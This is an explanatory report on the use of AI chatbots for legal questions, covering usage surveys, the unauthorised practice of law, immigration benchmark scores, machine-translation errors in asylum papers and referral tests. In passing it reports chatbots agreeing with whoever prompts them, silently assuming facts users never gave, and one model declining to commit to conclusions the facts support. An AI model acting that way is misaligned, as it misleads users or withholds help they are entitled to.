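# Using AI chatbots for legal help: how reliable they are and whether they practise law without a licence

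## What people ask chatbots about the law, and the rules such help runs into

Many people now take legal problems to AI chatbots. They ask how an appeal works or which immigration form to file. They paste in a lease or a court notice to find out what it means, and they have the chatbot draft a letter to the landlord or a court filing. They typically use a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, rather than one built for legal work.

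Chatbots' answers to legal questions are sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong, and a person with no legal training has few ways of telling which. US states have long reserved certain legal work for licensed lawyers, and a nonlawyer who does that work for someone else engages in the unauthorised practice of law. Legislators and judges wrote those rules with human beings in mind, and how they apply to a chatbot, or to the company that runs it, remains unsettled.

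### What people ask

*Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) gives the most detailed count. It used a language model to sort 2,122 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of logged chatbot conversations, by type of request. Two reviewers with computer science backgrounds checked 200 of the labels. Of the 2,122 conversations, 1,367 had some legal content. The main request in 52.1% of these was for advice on the user's own rights and options, such as "Can my landlord evict me for this?" In another 21.4% it was for an explanation of a legal concept, in 13.2% for the steps, forms or deadlines of a procedure, in 10.0% for a drafted document, and in only 1.4% for a review of an existing document. Among the 972 conversations that sought practical guidance, immigration was the largest topic at 14.1%, followed by criminal law at 11.4%; housing and property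 made up 8.3%.

In a British study, the legal reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, asked people to share chats they had already had about live disputes, and 77 did. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* lists faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions and dismissals among the frequent topics. The Law Gazette's examples include one person who asked for help with a disputed parking fine and another who asked how to address the magistrates. Someone pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in normal language. Someone else, with a bailiff chasing council tax on a home they had left months before, wanted a script for the phone call. Drafting was among the most frequent uses and was more prominent than in the WildChat logs, though people chose which chats to share and may have held back the more embarrassing ones.

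A few people run a whole case with chatbots. Lynn White, who was behind on payments for a mobile home in Long Beach, California, and could not afford a lawyer, used ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity to research case law and draft responses in an eviction appeal. White won and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent, Marcus reports in *The new public defender*. This is only one case, and judges have sanctioned other people for filing chatbot-written papers that cited cases that do not exist.

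### How many people do it

In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. They found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% who said in August 2024 that they had ever tried one. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. None of the published questions is about legal advice.

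The best figure for legal use comes from a British survey by JUSTICE and its partner, which questioned 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026 and matched the sample to the national population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it, which is 16.3% of that group and about 7% of everyone surveyed. Among people with a dispute, 26% of 18-to-24-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so the sample probably included too few people who are rarely online, and the true rate may be somewhat lower.

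No comparable figure exists for the United States. A circulating claim that 65% of Americans have asked a chatbot for legal help comes from Hollenbeck (2026), in *Survey*, a post on the website of Rev, a company that promotes legal AI workflows. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 49% of Americans use chatbots for anything. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, say that nobody knows how often chatbots give legal advice.

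Chatbot companies could count how often people ask about the law, and one has published a partial count. Researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, classified a sample of conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 6% the user sought personal guidance, meaning they asked what they should do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) lists law as one of nine domains, outside the top four. The fourth largest, personal finance, accounted for 11% of these guidance conversations, so requests for legal guidance made up at most about 0.7% of all conversations in the sample. This figure excludes general questions about the law, and the requests it includes tend to be serious, such as those about immigration pathways.

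Court records offer indirect evidence of chatbot use. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of non-prisoner federal civil cases in which a party had no lawyer rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise and flagged signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of recent complaints not written on standard forms. The rise coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't show that chatbots caused it.

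### Cost and the justice gap

Americans accused of a crime get a lawyer if they cannot afford one. People in civil cases generally have no such right, though they can lose a home or custody of a child (Legal Services Corporation, 2022). The corporation, the country's largest funder of civil legal aid, uses the term "justice gap" for the difference between the legal help low-income people need and the help they get.

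In a survey of about 5,000 adults for the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022), low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. Of those who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. Among low-income Americans overall, 53% doubted they could find a lawyer they could afford. Free legal aid meets only part of this need. To qualify in 2026, a person living alone can earn at most $19,950 a year, and the organisations the Legal Services Corporation funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them, according to its *LSC says $2 billion needed*.

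Many people go to court without a lawyer. They are called self-represented litigants, or "pro se" litigants in American usage. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites estimates that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine or a relative. Some Claude users said in their chats that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

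In JUSTICE's British survey, only 6% of chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to an advice charity or helpline. They were also younger and more often employed. Unmet need explains why a person without a lawyer would try a chatbot, but it does not follow that chatbots are reaching the people with the least help. JUSTICE suspects that the gap may be widening for some groups.

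### How a general assistant produces a legal answer

A general assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training steers it towards answers that people find helpful. This basic procedure does not include looking up statutes. The model is usually right about rules that its training text stated often and correctly, but where that text was thin or mixed up the law of several states, it can produce a wrong sentence that reads as smoothly as a right one.

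A hallucination is a statement by a model that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. In legal work, the notorious kind is the fabricated citation, which refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. A misgrounded citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. It is harder to catch, because anyone who looks up the source will find it and may well not check whether it supports the claim.

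The training text also ends at a certain date, called the training cut-off. Lind (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Ready to Tackle Immigration Law* that a model trained on text up to 2024 contains nothing about the second Trump administration, and immigration policy has changed a great deal since then. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up documents or web pages and gives them to the model before it answers. Many assistants can search the web this way, but they do not do so for every question, and the model still composes its answer by prediction from what the search found. Lind reports that in a recent test of immigration answers, even models with web search supplied less than a third of what experts wanted on the rules of 2025 and 2026.

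Retrieval cannot supply facts that the user leaves out, and people without legal training often do not know which facts matter. In a survey cited by Lou and Shin, federal judges and court clerks complained that self-represented litigants omit material information or bury it in a long narrative. A good lawyer would ask for the missing facts, but models often answer without them. Lou and Shin also cite an experiment with incomplete, non-legal prompts, in which models silently assumed a value for the missing fact and answered anyway 41.1% of the time.

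In every field covered, the attorneys who read chatbot transcripts for Escher and colleagues complained that the chatbots failed to ask about important facts. A personal injury lawyer noticed that chatbots advising people after a car crash did not ask about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only the broken bones. This kind of error is in some ways worse than citing an invented case, because every sentence in the answer can be true and there is nothing to look up that would expose the problem.

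### Legal information, legal advice and unauthorised practice

Legal information is a general statement of what the law is or how a procedure works. Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and tells that person what to do. In a typical US state, anyone may give legal information, but only a lawyer licensed there may give legal advice. The ban on unauthorised practice also covers speaking for someone else in court, preparing pleadings (the documents in which each side sets out its case) and drafting instruments such as deeds. People may still represent themselves, because the ban applies only to work done for others. The details vary by state, and so do the penalties, which can include a court order to stop, a fine or jail.

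The usual justification is consumer protection. Lawyers must pass exams and character checks, and they owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality. Clients can also sue them for malpractice if they mishandle a case, which a nonlawyer's customers generally cannot do. But the rule also protects lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues acknowledge earlier research which found that lawyers started more of the complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers did, and that most enforcement officials reported few serious injuries to consumers in a given year.

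To study how chatbots respond when a request comes close to unauthorised practice of law, Escher and colleagues collected 65 court decisions on such practice in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each decision into a three-message conversation, written from the point of view of the person the nonlawyer had helped. For each conversation, they wrote rules for marking the replies, based on the judge's reasoning.

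An Ohio foreclosure case shows how fine the distinction is between giving legal information and practising law. A chatbot may describe the process and list the defences homeowners typically raise, but telling this homeowner which document to file counts as practising law. So does suggesting any wording, or even offering a template, though the chatbot may copy the user's own words into a form the user has already chosen. It may point to places where people can look up case law but may not name a case to cite.

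In 58.4% of 26,910 responses, the 23 models tested did the kind of work that courts had forbidden, with rates for individual models from 20.3% to 88.5%. The test shows that chatbots asked for such work will very often do it. It doesn't measure how often ordinary legal chats contain advice, because the researchers wrote the messages to ask for exactly that work. A language model marked the responses, and its agreement with the human markers was decent but not close. The judges in those 65 cases were also ruling on people and businesses, not chatbots. Whether a chatbot can practise law at all is the central question in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a suit that an insurer filed in March 2026.

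### An asylum question in three messages

Suppose someone in the United States asks a chatbot, "What is the deadline for asylum claims?" The correct answer is one year from arrival, with exceptions for changed circumstances, such as a coup in the home country, and for extraordinary circumstances that explain the delay. This is legal information in any state: the answer is the same whoever asks, and a librarian could read it from a government web page.

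The user then asks, "I arrived 14 months ago, can I still apply?" A chatbot can avoid giving legal advice by restating the rule, listing the exceptions and suggesting an immigration lawyer or a legal aid office. If it replies "No, you have missed the deadline" or "Yes, you probably qualify for an exception", it has given legal advice, because it has applied the law to one person's facts.

Either reply could also be wrong, because the 14 months alone do not settle the question. Someone who held a valid student visa until last month may well fit an exception, but a person who does not know that the visa matters will not mention it, and a chatbot that does not prompt for it will answer without it. The lawyers working with Escher and colleagues warned that a mistaken "no" can make someone abandon a good claim, and that a mistaken "yes" can bring a person with a weak claim to the attention of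 deportation officials.

Users also ask chatbots to fill in forms. Typing the user's own answers, word for word, into a form the user picked is clerical work that a nonlawyer can usually do. But the asylum application requires applicants to explain why they fear going back and on which legal ground: race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A chatbot that chooses the ground, or turns a rambling account into a persuasive statement, is drafting a legal document for someone else. It also has to collect sensitive facts to do this. The immigration lawyer on the panel objected to a chatbot that asked about visa overstays and arrests, because what users type into a chatbot lacks the confidentiality of what clients tell a lawyer.

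To the user, nothing changed between the first message and the third. The interface and tone stayed the same, each request followed naturally from the last answer, and nobody signed an engagement letter or paid a fee for advice. This drift towards asking for guidance is common in real use. In 31.4% of the guidance-seeking conversations that Mohseni and Spanakis studied, the request for guidance came only after the opening message, so a filter that checked only opening messages would miss it.

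In the audit by Escher and colleagues, the share of replies that referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid group fell by 12.6 percentage points between the first message and the second for the median model. Telling the chatbot where one lives, which is sensible because the law differs by state, made 21 of the 23 models more likely to give legal advice. Even in immigration, the field with the lowest rate, 52% of responses contained legal advice.

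How often a chatbot crosses the line also seems to depend on what its developer wants. In 2023 Anthropic's written principles for Claude favoured the response that least suggested specific legal advice. The 2026 version omits this and compares Claude to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, crossed the line 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. But Fable 5 was Anthropic's top paid model and Haiku 4.5 its free default, so the policy change may account for only part of the difference.

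## Immigration questions: the Immigration Bench test of 25 models

Among the WildChat users who wanted practical legal guidance, more asked about immigration than about any other subject. The most thorough test of models on such questions is *Immigration Bench* (2026), which Vals AI, a startup that tests AI models, built with the Talent Mobility Fund, a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy. By 28 October 2026, Vals AI had tested 25 models on 262 questions about US immigration law. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the items on the experts' checklists but gave a fully correct answer to only 26.3% of the questions.

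### How the test works

Immigration experts wrote each question from the point of view of one of seven kinds of people who might ask it, including international students, university advisers, employers and people whose permission to stay is temporary or insecure. They also supplied a rubric for each question, a checklist of what a fully correct answer must contain. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, a running log of its results, describes a conversation of several turns between the model and a simulated person, so the model can ask for missing facts before it answers, as a lawyer would.

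An invented example shows how the scoring works. Suppose a woman has applied to renew a work permit that runs out next month. The government used to extend many such permits automatically, so people could keep working while they waited. According to Mayer Brown's *United States Mobility 2025 Highlights and 2026 Outlook* (2025), it no longer does this for renewals in multiple categories filed on or after 30 October 2025.

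A rubric for her question might check that the answer does five things: ask when she filed, ask which category of permit she holds, explain how to check on the renewal, warn her about the consequences of working without a permit, and tell her that the automatic extension has ended. An answer that did everything except the last would have a rubric score of 80%, but it would not be fully correct, and she might keep working after losing the right to.

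A model's overall score is the average of these percentages across all the questions. Vals AI says its methods include using a language model to mark answers against a rubric. It also keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in the training data for later models.

### The scores

The table gives the best result from each of eight developers, along with two of the cheaper models.

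| Model | Developer | Rubric score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 75.4% | $2.11 |
| Wonder Full | Meta | 71.2% | $0.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 70.1% | $0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 68.3% | $0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 68.1% | $0.51 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 68.1% | $0.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 67.8% | $0.23 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Xiaomi | 67.5% | $0.02 |
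| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 61.8% | $0.09 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Google | 55.7% | $0.02 |

Most of the models scored close together. Six of them, from Kimi K3 down to Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, are within one percentage point of each other, and with 262 questions a gap that small probably means nothing. Price is also a poor guide to quality, since MiMo comes within eight points of the leader at about a hundredth of the cost.

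People who use a chatbot for free may get a weaker model. In a similar Vals AI test, in which models coached a simulated client through a money problem, the default models in ChatGPT and in Google's free AI products ranked 25th to 28th out of 28, scoring 11 to 19 points below the leader. If the same holds for immigration, most people use models that would score below 75.4%.

Developers have released newer models since. Vals AI has announced results for two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but only on other subjects. They may not do better on immigration. On Vals AI's test of tax work, which also depends on detailed official rules, Fable 5.2 scored 32.1%, compared with 50.8% for Fable 5.1.

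### Why three-quarters of the items is not three-quarters of the answers

A fully correct answer has to satisfy every item on its rubric. If each item had an independent 75.4% chance of being satisfied, an answer judged on *n* items would be fully correct with probability 0.754^*n*, which is 43% for three items, 24% for five and 6% for ten. The observed rate of 26.3% corresponds to *n* = log 0.263 / log 0.754, or about 4.7. The two figures are therefore consistent if the rubrics have about five items each and the model's failures fall at random.

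Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. Rubrics in legal tests can be much longer than five items. *LexRubric* (2026), a test on Chinese law, has 12,337 criteria for 649 questions, an average of 19 each. At that length, random failures would leave only about one answer in 200 fully correct. If the immigration rubrics are similarly long, the failures must cluster, with the model getting some questions entirely right and missing many items on others. Some clustering is likely anyway, because a model that lacks a rule will tend to miss every item that depends on it.

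Another calculation needs no assumption about randomness or rubric length. Fable 5.1, the best model, answered 69 of the 262 questions fully correctly, and each of those counts as 100%. Since its overall average was 75.4%, its other 193 answers must have averaged about 67%. Those answers therefore missed, on average, about a third of what the experts wanted.

### People with temporary protection

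Even the best model met only 63.9% of rubric items on average for the group that Vals AI calls most vulnerable, which includes people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) or Temporary Protected Status (TPS).

DACA covers people who came to the United States without authorisation as children. It makes them eligible to work and temporarily protects them from deportation. It offers no direct path to citizenship, according to The Forum Daily, an immigration newsletter. TPS lets people from a country in crisis stay and work for a limited period, and the government decides country by country whether to renew it.

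In 2025 the government moved to end TPS for many countries. National Immigration Forum's *Legislative Bulletin* (2025) lists Afghanistan, Cameroon, Haiti, Honduras, Nepal and Nicaragua, and reports that more than 620,000 Venezuelans were at risk of losing protection. Lawsuits followed, and one over Haitians' status reached the Supreme Court. Tangle reports that Justice Samuel Alito rejected the claim that racial animus lay behind the decision to end that status. When a person with TPS asks a chatbot "Can I still work?", the rule may therefore have changed several times since the model's training text ended.

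Questions from TPS holders and university advisers got the lowest scores with all 25 models. Vals AI concludes that the most vulnerable users get the weakest answers, which is true, but university advisers are professionals asking on behalf of foreign students. They probably ask about the same kind of rule as TPS holders. For example, Mayer Brown's list for 2025 includes a proposal to replace open-ended stays for students with fixed periods of two or four years.

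### Rules from 2025 and 2026

The models did worst on recent policy. They met 7.3% of rubric items on rules from 2025 and 2026, compared with 64.0% on established law.

These figures come from runs without web search. Vals AI also reports that the best model with search met 43.1% of the items on recent rules, while all 25 models combined met only about 29%, counting an item as met if any model met it. A single model cannot score higher than a combined result that includes its own answers, so the combined result must come from runs without search. The same runs together met about 93% of all the items in the test. Vals AI sets that number directly beside the best model's 75.4%, so the scores in the table almost certainly come from runs without search too.

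Press accounts have blurred the distinction between results with and without search. Lind's figure for models with search, less than a third, doesn't match the 43.1%. Lind may be averaging several models with search, or may have mistaken the 29% for a result with search. By either figure, the models' answers left out most of what the experts wanted.

Judging by the pooled figures, recent rules are also a small part of the test. All the models together missed about 7% of the items overall, but about 71% of those on recent rules. If Vals AI counts items the same way in both figures, recent rules can make up no more than about a tenth of the test, since otherwise the misses on them alone would exceed 7% of all items. The headline scores therefore mostly measure knowledge of older law. Someone whose problem depends on a change made this year can expect much worse than 75% accuracy.

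Such problems are common. Migration Policy Institute's *U.S. Policy Beats* counts more than 500 immigration policy actions in the first year of President Trump's second term. More changes followed. Law360's *Immigration Policy Marked By Uncertainty So Far In 2026* (2026) describes a new rule that anyone seeking a green card (permanent residence) must file from outside the country. It also reports that the government stopped granting immigration benefits to nationals of the countries on its travel-ban list.

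Search helps most where someone has clearly explained a rule change. It raised the average score by 10.4 points on employers' questions, 6.0 points on university advisers' questions, and less for every other group, including people with DACA or TPS. Without search, no model's answers reflected a March 2026 change in how Immigration and Customs Enforcement deals with violations involving Form I-9, which employers use to confirm that a new worker may legally work. Law firms write about such changes for their business clients, which may be why scores rose most on employers' questions.

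In a small French test, *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) gave two models the profiles of 52 invented job candidates and asked which residence permit each candidate needed. Here too, looking things up helped: both models chose the right permit more often when software first retrieved the relevant official texts for them. But the researchers had put together the collection of documents it searched, whereas a chatbot searching the open web has to find the right page and work out whether it is still up to date.

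The fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, shows how hard that can be. The government announced a $100,000 fee in 2025. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the fee was an unlawful tax, and Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/14/26* (2026) reported in August that the courts were blocking it. By the end of September the government had extended the same restriction for another year, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). If an employer had asked a chatbot in October whether it had to pay, the chatbot's search could have returned both pages. The correct answer would depend on whether the court's order still stood and whom it covered.

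Much of what immigration lawyers know is scattered. Vals AI points to agency policy memos and trends in how officials decide cases, which are spread across the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department, the immigration courts and lawyers' own practice. Some of this knowledge may never reach the web. Vals AI concludes that better models alone will not fix the problem and that developers will have to work with people who have this knowledge. Its figures support this conclusion for recent rules, where even the 25 models together failed to meet most items. The conclusion is weaker for the rest of the law, where the models together met nearly every item, so the knowledge is in the training text and some model has learned it.

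### Explaining the law and applying it

Every model was better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the person asking. This matters because most people who ask a chatbot about immigration want to know whether they themselves can stay, work or travel.

The models could ask the simulated person for more facts, and some asked many more questions than others. The models that asked more did not score higher overall, even though lawyers often complain that chatbots answer too soon. The extra questions earned credit on the rubric items about fact-finding, but the legal guidance was no better.

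The one-year asylum deadline illustrates a possible reason. Asking "When did you arrive?" helps only if the chatbot then connects the reply to the deadline and asks whether an exception applies. If the user replies "14 months ago" and the chatbot just recites the general rule, the question has not helped. The comparison is also between different models, and those that ask many questions may be weaker in other ways, so it does not show that a given model would do just as well if it asked none.

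Immigration Bench gives marks for applying the law to one person's facts, which the audit by Escher and colleagues counted as crossing the line into unauthorised practice. A chatbot that gave only legal information would therefore do well in that audit and badly in this test. Vals AI has found a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which was not among the 25 models tested here. Terra loses marks on legal and tax questions because it often declines to commit to a conclusion that the facts support.

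A smaller test, *ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026), shows how a model can misapply a rule. Shportun trained a small open model on 17,058 questions and answers built from government pages and other sources. One question asked what an immigration officer should do after finding that an applicant has shown "extreme hardship", which is a condition for waiving certain bars to admission. The model replied that the officer should approve the application. In fact the officer must still weigh all the circumstances and may refuse, so an applicant who believed the model would wrongly expect approval.

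The same model was asked when the Vietnam hostilities ended under US immigration regulations. It gave the date of the fall of Saigon in 1975, but the regulations set the end in October 1978. This is a typical hallucination because the date is real and famous but is the answer to a different question.

Shportun also put 101 of the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, without letting it see any documents. Its answers were fully correct 24.8% of the time, close to the 26.3% in Immigration Bench, but the match is probably a coincidence. Many of Shportun's questions are trivia that no applicant would ask, such as what majority the Senate needs to waive a certain paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the questions and reference answers from the source documents, then marked all the models' replies, including its own. Shportun states that no model under test had generated the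 reference answers, which seems to contradict the paper's account of how they were made. Claude's role in writing and marking the test should, if anything, have raised its score, so the low result suggests that even a strong model does poorly on immigration details when it answers from memory.

### Weighing the results

The Immigration Bench leaderboard has no score for immigration lawyers, so it is hard to say how bad 75.4% is. The rubrics list what experts, given time to think, believed a complete answer should contain. A busy lawyer answering the same questions in a chat window would miss some items too. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* describes an earlier Vals AI study that tested both lawyers and AI tools on legal research and found the tools more accurate. But looking up the law for a colleague differs from advising a frightened client, so that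 result does not establish how lawyers would do on Immigration Bench.

A score for lawyers would be of limited use anyway to someone who cannot get a lawyer. Vals AI concludes that no model is good enough to be trusted with immigration guidance. The full report, as Lind quotes it, is more careful and warns against relying on AI tools to give people independent advice about their own cases. The figures support that warning, but they don't show that a person without a lawyer would do better to ask a relative than a chatbot, because nobody gave relatives the same questions.

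If a language model marked the answers, as in Vals AI's other rubric tests, that adds some doubt about the results. RAND, a research organisation, warns that existing methods of this kind are biased and can diverge from experts' judgement, particularly in specialised fields. Marking errors affect the share of fully correct answers more than the average score. If a marker wrongly fails one item in an otherwise perfect answer, that answer no longer counts towards the 26.3%, but its rubric score falls only slightly. The true share of fully correct answers could therefore be higher than reported, or lower if the marker was lenient.

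Incomplete answers are not always harmful, either. In Vals AI's financial coaching test, about 95% of the failed items were advice that the model had left out or only partly given, and outright errors were rare. The same may well be true of immigration answers. Failing to remind someone to keep copies does no harm, but leaving out the rule in the work-permit example is as bad as a false statement. A percentage of items doesn't distinguish harmless omissions from serious ones, so a better test would report separately how many answers could lead a person to miss a deadline, lose a status or work illegally.

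The choice of askers also limits how widely the average applies. At least three of the seven groups (international students, university advisers and employers) are concerned with study or work. Someone fighting deportation, or a family separated by a refused visa, may have quite different questions.

### What applicants report

There are few accounts of people using chatbots for their own immigration problems, and they rarely include the outcome. The best known is from a 2025 *New Yorker* article by the journalist Peter Hessler. When the Department of Homeland Security was threatening Harvard's international students, a Chinese student there, called Chen in the article, took the problem to ChatGPT instead of a lawyer or the university's international office. Over one evening the chatbot produced a 32-page document with timelines, scenarios and the estimated likelihood of each, and Chen felt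 calmer afterwards.

An immigration lawyer objected to this in *Straight From the Horse's Mouth* (2025), a post for the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), arguing that percentages give a false sense of certainty about decisions that depend on officials' discretion and on policies nobody outside government has seen. This is a good point, especially for a government that was changing course from week to week. The lawyer's evidence is weaker, because it consists of ChatGPT's reply to a prompt that criticised the student's use of AI. The chatbot agreed at length, but chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, so this proves little about either side.

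Feeling calmer has some value, and a list of possible scenarios can help a person prepare to meet a lawyer. But it would be bad if a student felt calm enough to skip making the appointment.

In Canada, WES (2026), an organisation that evaluates foreign credentials, found that international students increasingly use chatbots to interpret visa rules, work-permit requirements and policy changes. It warns that the tools spread outdated information faster and reinforce the misleading idea that a place to study leads to a right to stay. This harms people who choose and pay for a course based on a rule that no longer exists. Students also get bad information from agents and from each other, and it isn't clear how much chatbots add to the problem.

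### Translation errors in asylum papers

The best-documented harm comes from translation, and most of it predates today's chatbots. In 2023 Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that machine translation was spoiling asylum applications. Translators had found names translated as months, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. These errors matter because asylum officers and judges look for inconsistencies in an applicant's story and can mistake a wrong date for a lie.

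One applicant, a Brazilian whom the report calls Carlos, spent six months in immigration detention in California. Carlos could not read or write and spoke only Portuguese, so Carlos filled in the asylum papers by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. The app got the names of the city and state wrong and reversed some sentences, and that version went to the court. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked on the case, believes the first attempts to get Carlos released were rejected because of these errors. Carlos was released in May 2020, after the two had started working together.

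It is unclear how common this was. Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, which had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications, said that one of its translators had seen problems from machine translation in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. The figure is one translator's estimate, reported secondhand, and people call in human translators when something has already gone wrong. Google replied that its free translation tool went through strict quality checks in all 133 of its languages.

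Carlos's app came from the generation of tools before ChatGPT, and current general assistants handle context much better. In Docketwise's *AI for immigration lawyers* (2025), a survey by a company that sells software to such lawyers, 66% of immigration attorneys and staff said they used AI for translation. This shows that professionals find the output useful, but not how often it is wrong. The 2023 critics expected the worst errors in languages with little digital text, and those are also the languages in which it is hardest to find someone to check a translation.

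That difficulty remains however good the models get. A law office can have a Portuguese speaker check the English form against what the client said, but an applicant alone in detention who speaks only Portuguese has to sign a statement they cannot read.

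## Eviction, debt and family problems: can a chatbot be the first place to ask?

Unlike immigration law, which is federal, the law on eviction, debt collection and divorce is mostly state law, so a correct answer in Ohio may be wrong in Texas. Free help is even more local, often one legal aid office for several counties or a self-help desk in a single courthouse. People who start with a chatbot need it to explain the rules accurately and name a nearby service that can help them further. Current models explain the rules fairly well but are poor at naming local services.

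### Twenty-three models as a first contact

In November 2026 Vals AI and the investor NextLadder Ventures published a test of 23 models as a first place to ask for legal help. They developed 504 scenarios with legal aid experts, under the law of California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. The published results cover 252 of these, and the rest are for private validation. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the model under test could search the web and ask that person questions. An automated evaluator scored each exchange against a rubric written by experts.

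Vals AI set its threshold for a dependable first contact at 80% of the criteria, and none of the 23 models reached it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max led with 76.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 74.9% and Meta's Wonder Full with 74.7%. Vals AI says the differences between these three are within its margin of error.

The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining a legal concept, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal aid group or a court self-help centre. With referral scores that low, a model can average 76% only if referral criteria are a minority of the rubric. The overall score therefore overstates how well the models serve someone who mostly wants to know whom to call.

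The 80% threshold is Vals AI's own judgement, and no real client took part, so nobody knows whether a better score would mean more people finding a lawyer or keeping a home. NextLadder also invested in Vals AI, which ran the test, as part of a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. The investment seems unlikely to favour one model over another, but both partners gain if legal aid groups come to treat the test as the standard.

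### Why referral is harder than explanation

Thousands of web pages explain how an eviction case works, and a good explanation applies to every tenant in the state, often for years. The right office to contact depends on the tenant's county, income and type of case, and on whether the office is taking new clients this month. That information may be on a single page of a small charity's website, and that page may be out of date. The models in this test could search the web and still did badly, so their training text doesn't fully explain the gap.

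The models tended to recommend national directories, with 21 of the 23 naming one in at least 70% of their final answers. A directory is almost never a wrong recommendation, but Vals AI's experts cautioned that it may leave the user to work out which of the listed programmes covers their area. A tenant with a few days to respond to an eviction suit has little time for that. Legal aid groups also turn away about half of the eligible people who approach them, so a useful answer would include a second place to try.

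Chatbots may also recommend law firms that have been penalised or closed. *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026) describes how Edward Romain, founder of the charity Blind Justice UK, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the top conveyancing solicitors, who handle house purchases, in Doncaster, England. All three put the same firm first, although the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which disciplines solicitors in England and Wales, had penalised it. For Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the regulator had forced to close seven months earlier. When Romain asked whether a Norwich firm was a good choice, none of the chatbots mentioned that it had been fined for failing to replace client money.

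The chatbots had relied on Google listings and review sites, where an "SRA-regulated" badge looks like a mark of quality. They found the disciplinary history when Romain asked about it specifically, but few people looking for a solicitor would think to ask.

The questions covered only three places, chosen by a campaigner, so they don't give an error rate. A person using an ordinary search engine would probably have seen the same glowing reviews. The regulator could also fix part of the problem. It takes its decisions offline after three years, and the charity wants it to end that policy and publish sanctions as data that software can read. The exercise is still a warning to developers who hope to raise a referral score by training a model to name particular offices more confidently.

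### Legal reasoning and lawyering

GPT-5 is easy to advise when it plays the client, because it writes clearly and can answer questions from a scenario in which someone has already defined the case. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) present problems this neatly throughout, which makes them a poor guide to the help people without lawyers will get.

They distinguish legal reasoning, which means applying the law to a well-formed question, from lawyering. They use "lawyering" to include all the work that comes before that, such as getting the relevant facts from a confused or upset person and working out what stage the dispute has reached. In well-known benchmarks such as LegalBench and LEXam, experts have already put the facts in order before the model sees them. A score on such a test is therefore an upper bound, the performance a user can expect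 if a lawyer writes the prompt. Claims that AI will widen access to justice depend on the lower bound, which is how well models do when the user leaves things out, uses everyday words for legal concepts and misunderstands the law.

In an invented example, a tenant asks a chatbot: "My landlord sent me a letter saying I owe $2,400 and I have to show up on the 14th. The heating's been out since January so I stopped paying. Can they do this?" The "letter" is a summons, the official notice that the landlord has sued and that a court will hear the case on the 14th.

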